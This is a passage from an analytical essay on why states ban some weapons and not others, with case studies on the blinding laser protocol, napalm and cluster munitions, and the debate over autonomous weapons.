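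If every attribute counted equally, blinding lasers would be the easiest of the six weapons to ban, and drones and cyber weapons would be the hardest, which matches what happened. But landmines and cluster munitions, which most states have banned, would be harder to ban than autonomous weapons, which no treaty restricts. Watts expects strong attributes to outweigh weak ones but does not say by how much, so one could choose weights to fit almost any outcome.

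Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied the scheme himself and predicted that states were unlikely to accept a specific regulation or a preemptive ban in the immediate future. The prediction has held for ten years. His main reason was uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier finding that weapons of questionable effectiveness are easier to ban. Blinding lasers were also untested in battle when states banned them. Perhaps governments give up weapons they expect to be weak but keep those that might turn out to be strong. If so, campaigners can try to influence the outcome by changing what governments expect.

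### Horror, verification and the number of states

Scharre and Lamberth agree that military value is the most important influence on whether states want arms control, but they consider it too simple to say that states only ban useless weapons. They argue that restraint has to be both desirable and feasible. States find it desirable when a weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value. Horror includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Publicity can change how horrible a weapon seems, so public attention can matter even if military value matters most.

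Scharre and Lamberth's main example is the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are more horrible, but states that have them keep them because they are so powerful. Gas is also useful, since the mere threat of it forces enemy troops into masks, in which they see, breathe and shoot less well. Yet most states have refrained from using it because of the suffering it causes and because they fear that the enemy would respond in kind. Scharre and Lamberth think this fear restrains armies in wartime far more than international disapproval does. Bashar al-Assad, who did not have to fear retaliation in kind, used gas against his own people in Syria.

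Feasibility depends on how many states must take part and whether they know exactly what they have agreed to, can comply in war and can check on one another. Simple rules work best. A ban on all use of gas was easier to keep than rules that let submarines attack some ships but not others. The drafters of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions put complicated exceptions into the definitions of the weapons, although the treaties look just as simple as the gas ban. American and Soviet negotiators could manage more elaborate rules because only two governments had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime.

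Formal inspections are not always necessary. The 1925 ban on the use of gas had none, and the landmine treaty has no formal inspection system, though its members report on the destruction of their stockpiles. But states need some way to see what others are doing, which is difficult with software. An autonomous missile can look the same as an ordinary one, and a government could change its software after the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting visible features instead, for example by prohibiting all small armed drones whatever software they run. This would be easier to verify, but armies would have to give up more. Because AI is widely available, more governments would also have to agree. Public concern might make a government more willing to accept a broader ban, but it would not make software easier to verify.

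### Judging usefulness before and after a ban

Landmines are a difficult case for the view that military usefulness decides which weapons are restricted. Armies laid hundreds of millions of them in the Second World War. Watts grants that mines were effective and widely deployed, which normally makes a weapon hard to regulate, and that patient lobbying made them open to regulation anyway. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine treaty, which fits the view, but Rutherford objects that security interests do not explain why the treaty exists at all.

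The view also risks circular reasoning, because people can easily conclude from a lasting ban that the weapon was never very useful. Watts writes that chemical weapons never seemed to offer enough advantage to count as effective, whereas Scharre and Lamberth present them as useful weapons that states restrained anyway. Both judgments were made in hindsight. A fair test would measure a weapon's usefulness as it stood before negotiations began, using military budgets, stockpiles, doctrine and recent combat. Landmines and cluster munitions would probably have ranked high, judging by their stockpiles and past use.

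Campaigners also try to change how useful governments think a weapon is. Watts observes that they already publish detailed studies of poor military performance, including one on the high failure rates of cluster bomblets. The ICRC's study of landmines and the letter from retired American officers served the same purpose. If such work succeeds, a weapon will seem to be of doubtful military use by the time states ban it. A later historian may then attribute the ban to low usefulness, even though the campaign helped create that impression.

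A weapon's usefulness also depends on who has it and whom they expect to fight. Britain did not ratify the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, but it supported renewing the ban in 1907, when it feared that air power would threaten its navy. It had also opposed a ban on bullets that expand in the body, arguing that it needed them in colonial wars. It joined that ban in 1907, but the ban applied only to wars among its members, so Britain could still use the bullets in its colonies. Britain's military interest determined the scope of the bullet ban but did not prevent it.

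Japan went further and almost abandoned firearms for 250 years. According to Scharre and Lamberth, tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After Tokugawa Ieyasu ended the country's civil wars in 1603, the new government took control of the gunsmiths and eventually ordered only a few hundred guns every two years. The government no longer faced rivals who had guns, though guns were no less deadly than before. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had no effective defense against them. Japan's move away from guns involved no public campaign and depended on a long peace that few states can count on.

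### Whether people prefer the more effective weapon

If the public judged weapons only by their results, arms control campaigns could use little besides evidence about performance and casualties. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tested whether the public judges weapons this way, using a conjoint experiment with 1,046 American adults in January 2023. This kind of survey experiment randomly varies several features of each option so that researchers can separate their effects.

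Respondents read that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia in the East China Sea and that the US military was considering a strike on an enemy weapons factory. Each proposed strike would use one of six types of weapon, have either a 95 or a 65 percent chance of success, and kill "some," "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and chose one from each pair.

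| Change in the strike | Average effect on approval, in points |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| 95 instead of 65 percent chance of success | +0.18 |
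| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

A better chance of success raised approval, but on average by less than using cluster munitions lowered it. Using nuclear weapons lowered approval by about five times as much as better odds raised it. Even when the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time. Allison and colleagues conclude that people use the type of weapon as a mental shortcut for judging what is acceptable. They also rank cyber weapons as the most favored, though the small difference in approval ratings between cyber and conventional weapons could be due to chance.

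Fear of retaliation does not explain the ranking well. About 87 percent of respondents expected a significant Chinese counterattack after a conventional strike, and nearly the same share expected one after a chemical strike. The public therefore seems to differ from the governments Scharre and Lamberth describe, which give great weight to the enemy's likely response.

The experiment is a limited test of the usefulness view because it surveyed members of the public, while the view is about governments. It also tested a 30-point difference in the odds of destroying one factory, which is a much smaller advantage than the ability to win a war that Watts had in mind. The sample came from an online panel of volunteers in one country, and the study did not include drones or autonomous weapons. Respondents had also grown up with the existing bans on chemical and biological weapons, so their aversion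 may partly result from those treaties.

Respondents also did not always support banning weapons they disliked. More than two-thirds strongly supported prohibiting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but less than a third strongly supported prohibiting cluster munitions.

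## The view that experts, gatekeepers and forums decide, and the blinding laser ban

A weapon that armies hardly need can stay legal for decades because nobody proposes to ban it. According to the third explanation, experts, gatekeepers and forums decide most outcomes. A few established organizations choose which weapons become international issues, and experts persuade the responsible officials that the subject deserves their time. Supporters of a ban also need a forum that can adopt a treaty, and its rules limit how strong the treaty can be. Mass public attention may help, but governments can act without it.

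### How issues get onto the agenda

Since the early 1990s, campaigns have led to bans on several weapons, but at least as many comparable weapons have attracted no campaign. The political scientist Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, traces much of this difference to gatekeepers, the organizations with the most connections to others in their field. In humanitarian arms control, the gatekeepers are the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. Smaller groups tend to take up an issue once either of them does, and an issue that both decline usually makes no progress.

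Carpenter gives examples in *The Politics of Advocacy*, a World Politics Review article about the book *"Lost" Causes* (2014). A small group of activists had warned about autonomous weapons since 2004, but other organizations virtually ignored them. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and within a month nine well-known organizations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. Autonomous weapons had no victims yet, and the public had barely heard of them. The gatekeepers passed over depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armor-piercing shells, although critics said it was harming the health of thousands of people in war zones.

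The timing in 2012 is good evidence that Human Rights Watch's decision mattered to other organizations, but weaker evidence that gatekeepers determine which weapons states ban. A gatekeeper may decline an issue because it expects to lose, in which case the same obstacles explain why there is no campaign and no treaty.

In *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) argue that Carpenter attributes too much power to gatekeepers. They studied six disarmament campaigns using interviews, links between websites and campaigners' career histories. They found the same small group of professionals repeatedly managing campaigns or sitting on steering groups, often after changing employers. In their account, these people steer organizations toward subjects that suit their expertise and careers, and new campaigns start when an old one frees up staff and money or when organizations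 compete to be first on a subject. Career motives are hard to prove, since someone who moves from one disarmament campaign to the next may simply care about disarmament. In both this account and Carpenter's, professionals choose the issue, and most of the public hears about it afterward, if at all.

### The Red Cross takes up blinding lasers

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances and guide weapons. A laser beam can destroy the retina because the eye focuses the light there, and looking through binoculars makes the injury worse. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995).

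Doswald-Beck, who was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, wrote the fullest account of the negotiations, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross, which governments attend, to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states interested in such weapons objected. Most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction and hardly discussed the proposal. Sweden raised the subject at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met with what Doswald-Beck calls the same indifference.

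This indifference among governments helped the weapon's supporters. A 1988 US Army legal memorandum, in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, cited Sweden's failures as a sign that anti-personnel lasers were lawful, on the grounds that nobody would need a new rule if existing law already prohibited them.

The ICRC had meanwhile begun searching military journals for signs that armies were developing the weapons. It found enough to call a meeting of experts in June 1989, and it held three more by April 1991. The second meeting dealt with the technology and its medical effects. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries attended in a personal capacity and discussed the law with some of the scientists. The participants disagreed about whether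 existing law already prohibited blinding, but the vast majority favored a new protocol to the CCW.

The meetings produced an answer to the argument that blinding is better than killing. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, reports that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of their casualties, and that half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days; soldiers blinded by a laser never return. Most people blinded by lasers would therefore have survived an ordinary wound, and many would have recovered. An enemy could also easily shoot a soldier who had just lost his sight.

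The experts did not persuade governments to act right away. The ICRC drafted a resolution for the next Red Cross conference, due in late 1991, but the organizers suspended the conference. Early discussions had already shown that agreement would be difficult. A few governments wanted the weapons, and many others saw no urgent problem and did not want to add to the laws of war.

### The landmine conference provides an opening

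The supporters of a laser ban got their chance in 1993, when France requested the first review conference of the CCW, mainly to strengthen the rules on landmines. Most governments were reluctant to add a second subject because they feared it would distract from mines, but Sweden pressed them until they left room for new protocols. The agreed wording did not mention lasers.

Support grew quickly once the subject was on the agenda. In August 1994, twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke about lasers at a preparatory meeting favored a ban on using them to blind. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Arkin counts 37 supporters by the time the committee on lasers first met in Vienna that September.

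The ICRC sought this support mostly by lobbying. Its delegates visited governments, and national Red Cross societies contacted politicians. The full expert reports were too long for lobbying, so in September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It also circulated written answers to the usual objections. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, conclude that the ICRC relied on expertise to persuade governments, without mobilizing the public or openly shaming anyone.

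News about actual weapons also helped. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair and said in its sales leaflet that the device could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Doswald-Beck writes that such news ended the indifference of many ministries, which had expected blinding lasers only in the distant future, if ever.

### The American reversal

The CCW decides by consensus, so 37 supporters were not enough. The United States could block the protocol, and it was close to producing the kind of weapon that worried the ICRC. This was the Laser Countermeasure System, a laser mounted on an M16 rifle. The Army described it as a device for disabling enemy optical equipment, but it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. The Army planned to buy about 2,500.

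Senator Patrick Leahy, who had led the effort against landmine exports, and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums asked the administration to support a ban in December 1994 and January 1995. President Clinton refused in February, saying that negotiations on lasers could divert attention from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing because the three legislators were also leading opponents of landmines.

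In May 1995 Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programs, many of which had not been public. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry about the lasers on July 31. Some in the armed forces also had doubts. Marines had taken experimental lasers to Somalia in January, and their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, had forbidden his troops to use them even to dazzle people temporarily. Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press comment that followed and further contacts by the ICRC with prompting a high-level review at the Pentagon.

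On August 31 the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first rifle-mounted lasers. The review ended the next day, when Perry announced that the Defense Department prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations on a ban. The department canceled the rifle-mounted laser on October 5, during the Vienna conference.

China had taken no position before the conference, but at the first session on lasers it agreed to negotiate. The chairman gave the subject only four half-day sessions, and a small group of the most interested states settled the most disputed wording. The conference adopted Protocol IV on October 13, 1995. It entered into force on July 30, 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

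### What Protocol IV forbids

The protocol bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Blinding need not be the weapon's only purpose. The ICRC insisted on stating this because France had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively," which would have exempted any laser with a second function. Permanent blindness means an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. A person with such vision cannot see at 20 feet what most people see at 200.

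| Activity | Status under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using a laser weapon designed to blind people permanently | Prohibited |
| Transferring such a weapon to another state or an armed group | Prohibited |
| Developing, producing or stockpiling such a weapon | Allowed |
| Using a laser designed only to dazzle people temporarily | Allowed |
| Using a rangefinder or targeting laser that may blind someone by accident | Allowed, but states must take feasible precautions, including training |
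| Using a laser against optical equipment | Allowed if any blinding is incidental; disputed for binoculars and gunsights |

The last entry is the most serious loophole. A laser can damage a camera without hurting anyone, but a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them intact and blinds the person using them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could reasonably call such an injury incidental, so the exemption does not cover it. Peters agrees but considers the exemption dangerous because armies could use it as an excuse.

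An American military lawyer took such readings further in a memorandum of November 1995, arguing that the negotiators had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier. Perry rejected this reading in May 1996, after Leahy and Evans had complained.

The ICRC had wanted a simple rule against blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. The United States and Britain objected that soldiers who blinded someone by accident might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that governments should worry more about their soldiers becoming victims. The United States and Britain prevailed, and the wording of the ban closely follows Perry's announcement of September 1. Ten states also wanted to prohibit production, but four others said that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The consensus rule gave the states that wanted to keep some lasers much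 control over the text.

### How much the public noticed

None of the main accounts cites an opinion poll on blinding lasers or a count of news stories, so the evidence on public attention is indirect. Doswald-Beck mentions "a certain number of articles in the press" and gives five examples. Three appeared in military publications, one of them in 1988, and the other two in *The Economist* and the *Washington Post*. News agencies covered the subject during the conference. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995), published by Inter Press Service, described an American soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in the Gulf War. Educated readers could have learned about blinding lasers, but nothing suggests that the subject became a major news story.

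Organized support came mostly from professional and veterans' associations. The World Veterans Federation (which Doswald-Beck calls the World Veterans Association) and the American Blinded Veterans Association passed resolutions, and the World Medical Association issued a statement. These groups could speak with authority about blindness and war. But a resolution requires only a vote at a meeting, and the accounts describe no petitions or protests. No coalition comparable to the landmine campaign formed.

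The letter to Perry shows a similar level of interest in Congress. Leahy and Evans recruited its 51 signers, who made up less than a tenth of the members. By comparison, the whole Senate had opposed landmine exports.

Few people therefore mobilized against blinding lasers, and the issue's salience was probably low, but the public still influenced the result indirectly. Governments called the review conference because of the outcry over landmines. The European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity endorsed a laser ban in resolutions about mines. According to SIPRI, representatives of nearly 70 non-governmental organizations followed the conference, but the media campaigns around it concerned mines. The mine talks broke down in Vienna, which made the laser protocol the session's only success and probably gave delegates another reason to finish it. Without the attention to landmines,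 supporters of a laser ban might have waited years for a suitable conference.

### Why governments agreed

Expert persuasion explains the growth of support best. Hardly any government was interested in 1988, but 25 supported a protocol by January 1995, before Norinco's sales leaflet and the Human Rights Watch report appeared. The ICRC's expert meetings and lobbying are the most obvious cause. Indifference may have made the lobbying easier, since a government with no laser program and no voters who cared had almost nothing to lose by supporting the ban. Expert persuasion explains the American reversal less well, because American officials knew the ICRC's arguments long before 1995 and continued to oppose a protocol.

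Low military value fits the American decision better. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Human Rights Watch, 1995) concluded from interviews with people in the American programs that the weapons had "very limited" military utility. Smoke and dust weaken the beam, and the operator cannot easily tell whether it has hit its target. The United States had spent more than $400 million on research without fully fielding any system. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban and so had a reason to belittle the weapon, but Pentagon officials reached a similar judgment. Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told the *Washington Post* that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding.

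Some parts of the armed forces wanted such weapons, however. The Marine Corps ranked a laser system fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat. The Army signed its production contract one day before Perry's announcement, so low military value alone had not stopped the program. Low value seems to have become decisive only after Human Rights Watch and members of Congress made senior officials ask what the weapon was for. The United States also had an interest in keeping blinding lasers away from its enemies, and the Pentagon's spokesman described the cancellation as a chance to stop them from spreading.

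A third reading, that the ban succeeded because blindness is easy to imagine, cannot explain why governments changed their minds. Blindness was just as easy to imagine in 1986, when they ignored the Swedish and Swiss proposal. Rosert and Sauer do point out that the new weapon had a familiar effect, and that loss of sight is among the injuries people dread most. This surely helped the ICRC make its case.

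The last possibility is that officials feared a future outcry. A government may give up a weapon because it expects voters to be horrified when they see the first victims, even if few people are thinking about the weapon now. Public opinion would then influence policy through officials' guesses about it, and earlier polls or protests would not show this influence.

Advocates of a ban argued that the public would object to blinding weapons. Rosert and Sauer report that the ICRC expected a public outcry over blinded soldiers. Human Rights Watch predicted that the public would find intentional blinding repugnant and warned of "prohibitive political costs." Peters thinks that the "dictates of public conscience," a phrase from the laws of war, must have been among the reasons for the ban, but offers no measure of what the public thought.

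There is much less evidence that officials shared this fear. Lodal said blinding was something "many people were uncomfortable with," which could refer to the public or to colleagues at the Pentagon. The timing is suggestive, because Clinton refused to support a ban in February and Perry accepted one in September. In between, Human Rights Watch named the programs and 51 legislators put their concern in writing, so officials had more reason to expect a scandal if American troops ever blinded anyone. The Pentagon also canceled the rifle-mounted laser, which critics had publicized most, although the Army could have argued that the protocol allowed it as a weapon against optical equipment. But all of this would also make sense if officials had decided the weapon was not worth an argument. Records of the Pentagon's debate in the summer of 1995 would be better evidence than the public statements.

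Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from people who worked for the ban. Doswald-Beck organized much of the ICRC's effort, Peters represented Human Rights Watch at the conference, and Arkin consulted for the organization. They may overstate the influence of advocates and understate the influence of arguments inside defense ministries that they never heard. But the sequence of events is well documented, and mass mobilization had no visible part in it. Experts and the ICRC built the majority for the ban, and a small amount of outside pressure led the Pentagon to reconsider a weapon that few senior officers wanted.

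### Lasers as a precedent for autonomous weapons

In 2015 Human Rights Watch presented the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons. It argued that states had prohibited a weapon before it came into wide use, without giving up useful applications of the same technology. Campaigners can also take encouragement from the ban's history. Most governments at first dismissed blinding lasers as science fiction, and the main opponent changed its position only weeks before the conference.

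The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied the same year that the laser ban was a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons. She objected, among other things, that these weapons do not inherently cause unnecessary suffering, that they offer important military advantages and that some armed forces already use them. The last difference from blinding lasers is real but slightly smaller than it sounds. Doswald-Beck notes that British warships carried a laser capable of blinding in the early 1980s, and at least two American service members suffered laser injuries in the Gulf War.

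Rosert and Sauer, who favor regulating autonomous weapons, also find large differences between them and blinding lasers. Blinding lasers caused one recognizable kind of injury, and negotiators could describe the weapon by what it was designed to do. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and it leaves no characteristic wound to show the public. Opponents of blinding lasers could also appeal to the established rule against unnecessary suffering, but no equally firm rule requires human control over weapons.

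Crootof's argument is the stronger one on a complete ban. The laser case shows that states can prohibit a weapon early and without much public attention, but that weapon had a narrow purpose and few defenders. The case is a better precedent for rules on use. Rosert and Sauer recommend that campaigners ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. Protocol IV already contains a duty of this kind, since it requires states to take precautions against blinding people with any military laser, including the many that remain legal.

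## Whether attention changed the outcome for cluster munitions

States declined to restrict cluster munitions in the 1970s, when few people had heard of them. In 2008, after a large campaign, more than a hundred governments agreed to ban them. Among the cases, this comes closest to a controlled comparison, because public attention had grown while the weapon was much the same. The comparison is still imperfect, since much else changed in those thirty years.

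### How cluster munitions harm civilians

A cluster munition is a container that opens in the air and releases bomblets, also called submunitions. *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie's (2009) history of the ban, describes an American bomb of the Vietnam War that held about 650 bomblets, each with 300 steel balls in its casing. One bomb could therefore spray nearly 200,000 balls. Borrie worked for the UN's disarmament research institute and watched much of the negotiations. Norway, which led the negotiations, paid for the book.

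Soldiers cannot aim the individual bomblets, so an attack on a target near houses is likely to hit the houses too. Bomblets that fail to explode remain dangerous long afterward. In June 1943 German aircraft dropped about 1,000 bomblets on the English port of Grimsby. Around a quarter exploded within half an hour, killing 14 people. The rest lay on roads and roofs and in hedges, and killed at least 31 more people after the all-clear.

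Many later bomblets trail a ribbon that steadies them and arms the fuse as they fall. If the ribbon catches on a branch, or the bomblet lands at an angle, the fuse may not work. A bomblet that is armed but unexploded takes much less force to set off than most mines.

Governments and manufacturers have usually claimed low failure rates, based on tests in good conditions. At a conference in Lucerne in 1974, a British delegate said the new BL-755 bomb's bomblets were sure to explode on impact. The British government later put their failure rate at 5 to 7 percent. The campaign group Landmine Action estimated that at least 9.6 percent failed in the Falklands War of 1982. After the 1991 Gulf War, the explosives expert Colin King reported that 20 to 40 percent of one older American type failed at some Iraqi positions, possibly because of soft sand or a low drop height. According to Borrie, independent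 checks always found more failures than armies or manufacturers claimed.

Even a low failure rate leaves many live bomblets when an army uses enough of them. The United States dropped more than 260 million on Laos between 1964 and 1973. If 30 percent failed, as the Laotian clearance agency estimates, about 78 million remained unexploded.

### Napalm and cluster munitions in the 1970s

In 1974 Sweden and six other countries proposed bans on cluster munitions and on napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to the skin as it burns. The CCW of 1980 included a protocol on incendiary weapons such as napalm but nothing on cluster munitions. Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, argues that greater public attention to napalm explains much of this result.

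Rosert searched the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* for both weapons from January 1945 to October 1980 and found 2,887 articles. She added 251 records of diplomatic meetings. She counted passages mentioning each weapon, protests and other public actions reported in the newspapers, and statements blaming someone for using, making or selling the weapon. *Salience and the emergence of international norms* gives these main counts:

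| Passages counted, 1945–1980 | Cluster munitions | Napalm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper attention | 445 | 3,245 | 7.3 |
| Mobilization reported in newspapers | 49 | 690 | 14 |
| Public blame | 89 | 734 | 8.2 |
| Attention in the UN General Assembly | 14 | 288 | 20.6 |
| Attention in the Red Cross process, 1971–1977 | 81 | 312 | 3.9 |
| Attention in the CCW negotiations, 1978–1980 | 35 | 174 | 5.0 |

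The order of events suggests that news coverage came before protest, although these totals alone could also mean that protest produced the coverage. During the Korean War, newspapers mentioned napalm regularly for a year before they printed anything blaming its users, and for almost two years before organized protest began. In March 1952 the *Guardian* described in detail a person burned by napalm, and churches and civic groups soon condemned the weapon. Attention lapsed after the war but revived quickly during the Vietnam War, when demonstrators also picketed the manufacturer, Dow Chemical.

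Cluster munitions received more coverage than napalm in only two years, 1945 and 1978. The 1978 coverage was about Israel's use of American cluster munitions against civilian targets in Lebanon, and no further events kept the subject in the news. Rosert also thinks napalm was easier to fear, because everyone can imagine being burned. Her sources linked napalm with fear 78 times and cluster munitions only twice.

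By the late 1970s the protests had ended and the press hardly covered the negotiations, but delegates still felt that the public expected them to do something about napalm. In the Red Cross and CCW meetings, they appealed to public opinion 21 times about napalm and never about cluster munitions. The United States accepted the protocol in the final days, and the Soviet Union followed. If Rosert is right, public attention can influence a treaty years after that attention has faded, because officials remember it.

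Rosert chose these two weapons to control for other explanations. The same conferences dealt with both, so the forum cannot explain the difference. American forces had used both heavily in Vietnam, and opponents of the protocol presented studies showing incendiary weapons were effective, so states were not just giving up a useless weapon.

Her answer about the forum is convincing, but her answer about military usefulness is weaker. Heavy use in Vietnam does not show that the two weapons were equally valuable for the next war. Borrie notes that armies in both Cold War alliances were developing bomblets that could pierce armor as well as kill soldiers, for a possible war in Europe. At Lucerne, the United States and several European governments attacked the Swedish-led proposal on cluster munitions. Its sponsors lost interest in 1976 and turned to subjects with better prospects, and by the preparatory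 talks for the CCW only Mexico still wanted a ban. The protocol on incendiary weapons restricted armies less than a ban on cluster munitions would have, since it still let them burn enemy soldiers.

Newspaper counts also miss some of the protest. Borrie describes demonstrations, shareholder resolutions and boycotts against Honeywell, a leading manufacturer of cluster bombs, but Rosert found only a few mentions of them in her two newspapers. The counts are still useful for measuring salience, because unreported protests do little to raise it.

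The 1980 agreement also shows that states could agree on a protocol without high salience. They banned weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, which armies had never widely deployed, and restricted landmines, which had caused no outcry comparable to the one over napalm. Rosert limits her argument that salience matters to rules that governments are likely to resist and that raise ethical more than technical questions.

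### From Kosovo to Lebanon

Diplomats largely ignored cluster munitions for the next two decades, and the treaties on other weapons may have contributed to this. *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a summary of Rosert's doctoral research from the Frankfurt peace research institute HSFK, describes the idea that rules against some weapons can make others seem acceptable. In her account, the rules on incendiary weapons and landmines had this effect on cluster munitions. Borrie describes a March 1997 meeting that fits this idea. Mennonite activists who had worked in Laos hoped that the landmine campaign would also take up cluster munitions, but Human Rights Watch replied that this could endanger the landmine treaty.

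NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 brought cluster munitions back into the news. NATO aircraft dropped about 1,765 cluster bombs containing 295,000 bomblets. On May 7, some fell around a hospital and a residential area in the Serbian city of Niš and killed 14 civilians. Landmine Action later counted at least 152 casualties in Kosovo from bomblets that had failed to explode. Such figures were new because a UN mine action center was systematically collecting data on accidents and clearance for the first time.

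The outrage faded quickly, and experts took over the subject, as they had with blinding lasers. The ICRC called a meeting in the Swiss town of Nyon in September 2000, and in December 2001 the CCW's members agreed to discuss explosive remnants of war. States with large stockpiles rejected limits on any particular weapon. The talks produced Protocol V, which left armies free to use cluster munitions.

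Most campaigners were not asking for a ban at the time. Human Rights Watch wanted a moratorium until governments had dealt with the danger to civilians. Vietnam Veterans of America, an early force behind the landmine ban, told delegates in 2001 that there was no case that banning bomblets would reduce civilian casualties.

Further wars made this cautious position harder to defend. The United States dropped about 248,000 bomblets on Afghanistan between October 2001 and March 2002. American and British forces used many more in Iraq in 2003, though campaigners had warned against it before the invasion. In November 2003 NGOs founded the Cluster Munition Coalition, which eventually had about 300 member organizations. Belgium adopted the first national ban in early 2006, despite protests from its arms industry.

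Israel and Hezbollah went to war that July. In the last few days of the 34-day conflict, Israeli forces covered villages, orchards and fields in southern Lebanon with bomblets. Hezbollah also fired cluster munitions at Israel. The CCW's members were due to hold a review conference in November, and the war put them under pressure to respond.

### The Oslo process and the Dublin treaty

According to *Banning Evil*, an article on the campaign, Sweden spoke for the European Union at the review conference in support of an agreement on cluster munitions, but the proposal failed. Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed a strong protocol. The members agreed only to discuss the subject further in 2007. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, then invited governments to a separate conference in Oslo.

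On February 23, 2007, 46 states declared in Oslo that they would conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 against cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians." This wording let a government join even if it believed its own newer weapons were harmless enough to keep. Over the next fifteen months, at meetings that included Lima, Vienna and Wellington, the participants argued about which weapons the wording covered.

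In the CCW, governments had tried to separate good cluster munitions from bad ones by technical features such as self-destruct mechanisms. Supporters of the Oslo process looked at what the weapons did to civilians, and expected any government that wanted an exception to justify it. Borrie considers this change in the burden of proof essential to the ban. In a later doctoral thesis, *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (2012), Borrie argues that theories based on states' material interests make the treaty harder to understand.

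The most damaging evidence against exceptions concerned the M-85, an Israeli bomblet with a version meant to destroy itself if it failed to explode on impact. In a report for the Vienna conference in December 2007, Norwegian government scientists, the aid organization Norwegian People's Aid and Colin King estimated that about one in ten of the self-destructing bomblets used in Lebanon had failed. Governments that owned recent designs could no longer easily argue that better engineering had solved the problem.

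On May 30, 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. Its members may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer the weapons. They must destroy their stocks within eight years and clear contaminated land within ten, though they can ask for more time to do either. They must also help victims. The treaty's definition of cluster munitions excludes those with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

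The other main dispute was about joint operations with the United States, which warned its allies that the treaty would make such operations difficult. Article 21 allows members to join operations with countries that might use cluster munitions, as long as the members do not use the weapons themselves.

Hundreds of campaigners lobbied delegates in Dublin, and people maimed by cluster munitions spoke to delegates throughout the process. Borrie describes a frenzy of media coverage, particularly in the last months. By then 46 states had been committed to negotiating a treaty for more than a year, so the peak in coverage cannot explain why the negotiations began. It may help explain why the ban was so broad and why so many American allies accepted it. Borrie credits political and public momentum in those countries with keeping the dispute over joint operations from stopping the treaty.

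### Why Britain changed sides

Britain had defended cluster munitions since the 1970s and used them in Kosovo and Iraq. In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), Petrova examines how Britain went from "spoiler" to "champion" of the ban. In rhetorical entrapment, a government finds it awkward to refuse what logically follows from its own public statements. In normative enticement, campaigners and other governments reward a change of policy with praise and a leading role. Both depend on an audience, though it can be small.

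Two of the British government's own decisions made it harder to defend cluster munitions. The first was joining the landmine treaty. In November 2006 newspapers reported on a leaked letter in which Hilary Benn, the international development secretary, told colleagues that it was difficult to oppose landmines while defending cluster munitions. The second was withdrawing the BL-755 on humanitarian grounds in 2007 while keeping the M-85. The government had then accepted that unreliable bomblets were a reason to give up a weapon, which made the findings from Lebanon especially awkward for it.

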